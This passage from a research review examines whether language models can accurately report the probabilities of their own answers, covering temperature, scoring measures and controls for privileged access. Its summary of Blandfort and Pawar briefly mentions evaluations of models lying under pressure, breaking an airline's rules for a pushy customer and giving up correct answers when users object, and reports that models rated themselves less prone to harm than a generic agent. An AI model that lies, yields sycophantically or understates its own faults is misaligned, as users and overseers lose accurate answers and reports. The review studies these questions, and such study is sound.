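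The pooled answers were poor partly because each simulated person's answers hardly varied. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. There was also almost no correlation (0.008) between how accurately it described the public's answers to a question and how closely its pooled answers matched them. A tester therefore can't infer from a model's accurate description of a distribution that its own answers follow that distribution.

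In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compare models' written estimates of survey responses with their token probabilities. They asked three open models to answer questions from the World Values Survey as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions, and they recorded the probabilities of the option letters. They also asked the models to write down the percentage of people who would choose each option. The written percentages were closer to the survey results, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities.

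On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one with the highest token probability, so at temperature 0 a model would never choose the option it had ranked first. The written percentages are the better choice for forecasting opinion, but they are often wrong about which answer the model itself would be most likely to give.

A flat description can also score well just because the distribution it is scored against is flat. When OLMo 3.1 32B was not told to answer as anyone in particular, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its written percentages out of 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's answers being spread almost evenly over the options.

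The largest gap between statements and choices comes from a study of airports. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had models play a traveller and give a probability for each of 300 American destinations. In a pilot test with Llama 3.3 70B and departures from Indianapolis, they also asked for a single destination 300 times:

| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
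|---|---|---|
| Single choices: share of Chicago O'Hare | 100% | 97% |
| Single choices: different airports | 1 | 2 |
| Stated distribution: different airports | 35 | 34 |
| Stated distribution: total for the top five | 58% | 46% |

At temperature 1, the five most likely airports had a combined stated probability of 46%, so O'Hare can't have had more than that. The stated probability for O'Hare, which the model almost always chose, was therefore at least 51 percentage points too low. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 barely narrowed the gap between the stated probability and the model's choices.

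Huang and colleagues interpret the single choices as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about all the destinations. They used the pilot to justify using stated distributions for the rest of the study, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model associates with travellers. But the same result is a reason not to use a stated distribution to predict the model's choices.

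The stated distributions also differed greatly between models. Huang and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The divergence between the stated distributions of Llama models of different sizes was 0.53 to 0.72, and the divergence between Llama 3.3 70B's stated distribution and its choices was 0.61 to 0.64. In a test of privileged access, a report can therefore be distinctive of one model and still not accurately describe what that model does.

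None of these studies asked a model to predict itself, so it would be a mistake to treat the models' answers as self-reports.

Models from 2026 also give too little variety when they imitate people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting people's survey answers, personality scores, ages and choices in economic games. Six leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Centaur-70B, which had further training on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%.

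This is weaker evidence of collapse than repeated calls with the same prompt. Many of the tasks ask for a prediction about a particular person, and good predictions vary less than people's real answers. For example, someone who knows only each person's age and sex should make similar predictions for similar people, even though their real answers differ. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of the six but the smallest error in the average, which fits this explanation.

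### Training the choices to match the statement

A developer can close the gap between statement and choice by changing the choices. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) do this with reinforcement learning. A reward for a single output can't tell the model whether it is sampling correctly, because each possible outcome is acceptable some of the time. Their method therefore samples 64 outputs for each prompt and rewards output $i$, with outcome $x_i$, according to how rare that outcome was among the other 63:

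$$A_i = 2\,(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i))$$

$q(x_i)$ is the target probability, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the other outputs that have the same outcome. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model produces 50 As and 14 Bs, each A gets a reward of −0.16 and each B gets +0.19, so training makes B more likely.

Giving all 64 outputs the same score for how well they match the target wouldn't work, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward, which would leave zero for every output. For the same reason, the method can't learn from a group of 64 identical outputs. A model as one-sided as GPT-4o was on the 70/30 target would almost never produce a B, so it would have very little to learn from.

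Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was often wrong but less one-sided. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. On 27 training targets for which the researchers could calculate the model's full distribution from log-probabilities, its median distance from the target fell from 0.37 to 0.09.

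The training also helped with kinds of distribution the model had not trained on. The median distance on these targets, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show by chance, fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with the correct distribution known, reduced it from 0.589 to only 0.478. As with GPT-4o, the error was mostly in the network's probabilities and not in the sampler.

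The small model's knowledge of the targets was also limited. It correctly named the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of the six main families of distribution. But when it had to write out outcomes with their probabilities for the kinds of distribution kept out of training, the median distance was 0.71. Naming a distribution, listing its probabilities and sampling from it are separate abilities, and a self-report in percentages requires the ability to list probabilities, even if the model names the distribution perfectly.

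Suppose someone asks this model how likely it is to answer heads, and it repeats the 0.5% from the prompt both before and after training. Its error falls from 67.3 percentage points to 3.6, although the report is the same, because training changed the model's behaviour. The training prompts asked for draws from distributions and never for predictions about the model. A tester who saw only the later result might mistake the agreement for the model's knowledge of its own probabilities.

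Researchers can also create agreement without changing the model. Liu and colleagues mixed each model's written percentages with its token probabilities, using weights fitted to keep the model's top answer in first place. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture agreed with the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages alone. The average distance from human opinion rose only from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for simulating surveys, but it agrees with the model because it includes the model's token probabilities.

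To separate self-knowledge from this kind of agreement, a tester needs prompts that don't reveal the answer. Removing the stated probabilities isn't always enough. Arabi and colleagues removed them in one test, where the model had to infer the distribution from context, such as the balls in an urn, and training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%. But a model could get its self-report right on such a prompt by counting the balls.

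The colour prompt is a better test because it doesn't imply any correct distribution. A tester could also train the model to answer "red" more or less often, without mentioning probabilities in the training, and then check whether its report changes too. Binder and colleagues did something similar when they retrained GPT-4o on Claude's answers, but they tested single predictions, not percentages.

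### When "almost always" is easy

If post-training has made nearly every answer close to certain, a model can report its probabilities accurately with almost no information about itself. Suppose a model gives its top answer 98.8% of the time on nine of a test's ten prompts and 50% of the time on the tenth. If it always reports 99%, its average error is only about 5 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the tenth prompt, where the probability was hard to guess.

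Such concentration is realistic. Before flattening, the models that Yang and colleagues tried to flatten had an average entropy below 0.08 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and a fair coin flip has 0.69 nats.) A choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.08 nats when one of them has a probability of about 98.5%. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain, but a few have plausible alternatives. Flattening raised the average only to about 0.12 nats.

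The model still has to name the right answer. GPT-4o chose A for the 70/30 target and switched to B when Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, so predicting its choice requires some information about how it responds to the prompt. But once the model has named the answer, reporting that it would choose it "almost always" adds very little information. A fair test should compare the model's reports with a constant report of 99% for the same named answers and include enough prompts on which the answers vary.

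Those prompts have to be chosen separately for each model. When Jang and colleagues asked models for an American city of residence 200 times at temperature 1, Qwen3-8B's answers had an entropy of 0.38 nats, about the same as a choice between two cities where one has a probability of 87%. Llama 3.1 8B's answers had an entropy of 3.35 nats, about the same as a choice among 28 equally likely cities. "Almost always the same city" would be a fairly good report from Qwen but a very bad one from Llama.

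## How the choice of target changes the verdict

For a single answer, the expected Brier score is lowest when the report equals the probability that the sampler gives that answer. A report that covers several answers gets the sum of their scores. If $r_i$ is the reported probability of answer $i$ and $q_i$ is its actual probability, the earlier formula applies to each answer, and the expected total is

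$$E[B] = \sum_i (r_i - q_i)^2 + \sum_i q_i(1 - q_i)$$

The second sum doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is the whole distribution that the answers are sampled from. That distribution depends on the sampler settings. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the ideal report for red from 0.50 to 0.685.

### Two reporters, two temperatures

Suppose two reporters predict the colour model's answers. The flat reporter gives red 0.50, blue 0.30, green 0.15 and grey 0.05. The sharp reporter gives red 0.70, blue 0.25, green 0.05 and grey 0.

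| | Flat reporter | Sharp reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, temperature 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total variation distance, temperature 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.018 |
| Expected Brier score, temperature 1 | 0.635 | 0.690 |
| Expected Brier score, temperature 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.467 |

Lower is better in every row. The flat reporter does better at temperature 1 and the sharp one at 0.5. Their distances are equal at a temperature of about 0.67. The 0.6 recommended for Qwen3 and the 0.7 that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used are both ordinary settings, but they fall on opposite sides of that point. Two testers using these settings could therefore disagree about which reporter is better without either making a mistake.

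The flat reporter's Brier score improves from 0.635 to 0.513 as the temperature falls because the answers become easier to predict, even though its report moves further from the target. A perfect report would score 0.635 at temperature 1 and 0.466 at 0.5, so a tester should subtract the matching value from each score before comparing across samplers.

### Which measures depend on the temperature

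Temperature never changes how single tokens rank by probability. Both reporters rank the four colours correctly, so each has a perfect rank correlation with both targets, and a tester who used only that measure would rate them equally.

Ranking across prompts is less safe. Suppose another prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 1 its top answer is likelier than red is on the colour prompt, 0.55 to 0.50. At temperature 0.5 the order flips, 0.60 to 0.685, because red's competitors are weaker. (If every prompt has exactly two one-token answers, such flips can't happen.)

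For whole answers, changing the temperature can change even which answers to a single prompt are more likely than others. In the earlier example with one text after B and ten after A, the B text is the most likely at temperature 1 but the least likely below about 0.18.

Changing the temperature often changes the probabilities of answers without changing their order. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that asked a model to name a single best album. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the answers at temperature 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0, and only one other album ever appeared. A report of 90% would identify the most likely album at every temperature but would be 8 points too high at 2.0. The share also fell less than it would under the formula for a single choice between two tokens, which gives 79% at 1.3 and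 71% at 2.0. This is another reason to sample whole answers again at each temperature instead of converting the frequencies measured at one temperature to another.

The choice between token probabilities and answer frequencies can matter less than the choice of temperature. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated demand, a model chose between products 1,000 times at each temperature. At temperature 1, token probabilities and counted choices gave nearly the same average share for Pampers, though individual choices varied far more.

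KL divergence is sensitive in a different way, because a single zero can make it infinite. Which zeros matter depends on the direction:

| Target | KL(target ‖ report), flat | KL(target ‖ report), sharp | KL(report ‖ target), flat | KL(report ‖ target), sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.135 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.099 | infinite | 0.134 | 0.008 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.051 | infinite | infinite |

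With the target first, the sharp reporter loses at temperature 0.5 despite being almost exactly right, because it gave grey 0% and grey has a 0.7% chance. This penalty is harsh when reports use whole percentages, since rounding down would produce the same zero. Once truncation removes green and grey from the target, the zero for grey does no harm. But with the report first, both reporters then get an infinite penalty for giving green some probability. Total variation distance and the Brier score stay finite in all these cases, so they are better defaults for a target that may contain zeros.

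Measures that compare texts are worse at detecting missing probabilities than wrong facts. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested the SelfReflect metric in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, an earlier version of their paper on it. The metric scored summaries with percentages above summaries that merely joined the possibilities with "or" in 83.5% of cases. When the worse summary had key facts wrong, the metric scored the better one higher in 99.8% of cases. A language model acting as judge chose the summary with percentages only 38% of the time, which is below chance. A good score on such a measure is therefore stronger evidence about which answers a model listed than about the probabilities it gave them.

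### A single report, the average or the likeliest

Because a model's reports vary between runs, a tester also has to decide which report to score. The model in the earlier example reports 100% in 12% of runs and each whole number from 45% to 55% in 8% of runs. If the true value is 50%, the most likely report, 100%, is 50 points off. The average report is 56%, which is 6 points off. A single report is off by 8.4 points on average.

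Averaging a model's reports can hide large errors in the individual reports. If the target probability is 50%, a model that reports 0% in half its runs and 100% in the other half has a perfect average, but no single report would be useful to a user. Binder and colleagues' spread test gives credit for this pattern, and *Me, Myself, and π* also averages predictions before scoring them.

A user normally gets one report, so the natural procedure is to score each report separately and then average the scores. Scoring the average report makes sense for measuring how much information the model has, as long as the study doesn't present the result as the accuracy a user can expect. Scoring the most likely report is right only if the model will produce its reports at temperature 0.

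### Agreement is not yet privileged access

Even a perfect report is no evidence of privileged access if another model could have made it, and changing the target can't fix this.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests how much of a model's self-description is really about that model. It uses nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules for a pushy customer. Each evaluation has several conditions. In one, the conditions are exam subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. The paper compares measured rates with predicted ones for nine models from six labs, with three of the models tested both with and without reasoning.

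| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
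| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it uses measurements that the model never had. The comparison with the generic question is fairer, and removing "you" from the question did not make the answers less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

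A null result means little if there was nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliably measured variation belongs to one model:

$$1 - (r_{\text{pool}} / c)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation with other models' average behaviour, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, since most models score poorly on the same subjects, but about 97% for some agentic evaluations. A test of probability self-reports needs a similar check, because the colour prompt can't reveal privileged access if every chatbot answers "red" about half the time.

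Naming the model did lower the answers on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, with models putting their own rates 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. A constant shift like that doesn't affect correlation, but it would worsen an absolute score.

The models gave their predictions at temperature 0, but each evaluation measured behaviour at its own settings. Blandfort and Pawar slightly overstate the case when they argue that this can shift levels without harming their correlations, because temperature can also reorder prompts, as in the example with red. But every predictor was scored against the same measured rates, so a poor choice of temperature is unlikely to explain why a generic question did as well as one about the model.

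The study found slight evidence of something more specific. After the researchers controlled for other models' average behaviour, predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). They note that general skill at reading the questions could also produce this correlation. Because the rates pool many prompts, the results concern broad tendencies and don't show whether a model can predict its answer to a single prompt.

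### Two controls from "A Reality Check"

The outside observer can be a simple classifier instead of another chatbot. *Can LLMs Introspect?: A Reality Check* re-examines experiments in which researchers derive labels from a model's activations, show the model some labelled texts and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers did at least as well as the models using only the fixed vectors that represent the input tokens before the network processes them, so success at this task need not mean that a model has access to its activations. In one task, the labels recorded how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B labelled 46% of the cases correctly, compared with 50% for the classifier. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

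The other control removes the clues from the text. The original labels came from a classifier trained to find ethical violations in a model's activations, so a model could predict them by judging the ethics of each text. The researchers shuffled the classifier's training labels, which produced a direction in the activations with no obvious meaning. Llama's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

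Both controls would suit probability self-reports. A tester could train a simple program to predict a model's answer probabilities from the prompt alone, and require the model's reports to be more accurate than its predictions. A tester who trains a model to answer "red" more or less often, as suggested earlier, could choose the new probabilities at random, so that general knowledge of chatbots would not help predict them. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which the paper reviews, similarly used randomly chosen preferences. Models without the special training guessed those preferences with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

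The paper also argues that privileged access isn't enough for strong introspection, which requires one internal state to represent another. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large, and it would often be right without representing the activations as such. Requiring such a representation is reasonable for claims about introspection, but a probability self-report can be accurate and useful without one.

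### Published verdicts by target

The table covers the main verdicts on related questions. Few of these studies asked for a percentage, and two asked about confidence in an answer instead of the probability of producing it.

| Study | Target | Training | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Top answer at temperature 0; spread of answers at temperature 1 | On own behaviour | Another model trained on the same examples | Positive for short answers |
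| *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* | Differences in log-probability | None | Nearly identical models | Negative |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | Word at temperature 0; probabilities stated after reasoning | None | Other models | Positive |
| Kirchhof and colleagues | 50 whole answers at temperature 1 | None in the main test | The model's single top answer | Mostly negative |
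| Geiping | Next-token probabilities at earlier tokens | On own logits | Most common answer for the same token | Partly positive |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour over many prompts | None in the main test | Other models; generic question | Negative |
| *Confidence Under the Hood* | Token probabilities, by rank | None | None in the rank comparison | Positive |
| *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* | Token probabilities, by rank | None | None in the rank comparison | Negative |
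| Comșa and Shanahan | Temperature, high or low | None | None | Positive, by example |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Temperature, high or low | None | Other models | Negative |

Some verdicts differ even though the target is the same. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) and *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) both compare stated confidence with token probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation. The earlier paper reports consistent alignment in OpenAI's models, strongest in GPT-4, while the later one reports little or no correlation in two models translating texts. The task is a more likely explanation than the target, because a sentence has many good translations and a model can be rightly confident in one that it had little chance of producing word for word.

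"Token probability" can also mean different things when an answer has several tokens. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, but the probability of producing both is 0.36. The paper takes its values from a separate pass without format restrictions, because forcing an answer into a fixed format excludes some tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, just as truncation does.

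Binder and colleagues got positive results at both temperatures, so temperature doesn't explain why they disagree with Song, Hu and Mahowald. A different temperature would hardly have changed Song, Hu and Mahowald's word-prediction result either. The studies differ in that Binder and colleagues trained their models, while Song, Hu and Mahowald compared nearly identical ones.

Training can change the target. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour changed too, so the reports partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. Geiping avoided this by recomputing the correct answers from the current weights at every training step.

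Changing the target could overturn the verdict on the ethical dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π*, where predictions were scored against stated probabilities and might fail if scored against actual choices. It would also matter for Geiping's probability question, which requires the exact percentage. An answer of 50% for red that was correct against the original target would be wrong against the distribution at temperature 0.5.

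The target explains only a small part of the disagreement, because most of these studies scored top answers, ranks or broad correlations, which temperature changes little. The control matters more, and the two studies with the most demanding controls both found negative results. One compared nearly identical models, and the other used a question about AI in general. If researchers start scoring percentages, the target will matter much more, because the same report's score could rise or fall by 20 points depending on the sampler's settings.

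### Questions that fix the target

A tester can remove much of the ambiguity by naming the target in the question. Each wording below comes after this opening: "Imagine a new conversation whose only message is 'Name a colour that some people like best'."

| Target | Rest of the question |
|---|---|
| Unmodified distribution | "At temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p, what is the probability that the first token of the reply is 'Red'?" |
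| Sampled distribution | "The software applies temperature 0.5 and then top-p 0.9. What is the probability that the first token of the reply is 'Red'?" |
| Top answer | "At temperature 0, which colour would you name?" |
| Answer distribution, without reasoning | "If 1,000 people sent this message at temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9, and you answered without reasoning, how many replies would name red and no other colour?" |
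| Answer distribution, after reasoning | "If 1,000 people sent this message at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p, and you reasoned before each reply, how many final answers would name red and no other colour?" |

It helps to add: "I'm not asking how many people like red best, or whether red would be a correct answer."

Published prompts usually fix some of these details. Binder and colleagues begin with "Suppose you were asked the following", which specifies the context but not the sampler. The word-prediction prompt in *Me, Myself, and π* specifies the sampler, but it treats answering at temperature 0 as answering "normally". Many people use a higher temperature. Geiping's question, "What probability did you assign, at the token 'cat'", refers to one position in the conversation and to the network's own distribution.

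*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) separates output from correctness by revealing the official answer to a test question in the prompt and asking how likely the model's own answer is to match it. The model then doesn't need to work out which answer is right. In one example, the official answer is A, but the model chose B in all five sampled replies, so a good report would be close to 0%, although five replies give only a rough estimate.

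The opening should quote the exact prompt, because a small change to it can change the answer. The model picked *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the single best album, but generally put it third or fourth when asked an open question about albums.

For the same reason, the report and the answer should be collected in separate conversations. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* added a field to the answer format for the model's confidence. On questions from outside the original domain, accuracy was 60.4% with the extra field and 65.4% without it. The paper therefore scored each confidence value against the answer from the same reply. A tester who asks for a probability and a colour together should likewise sample the colour with the probability question included in the prompt.
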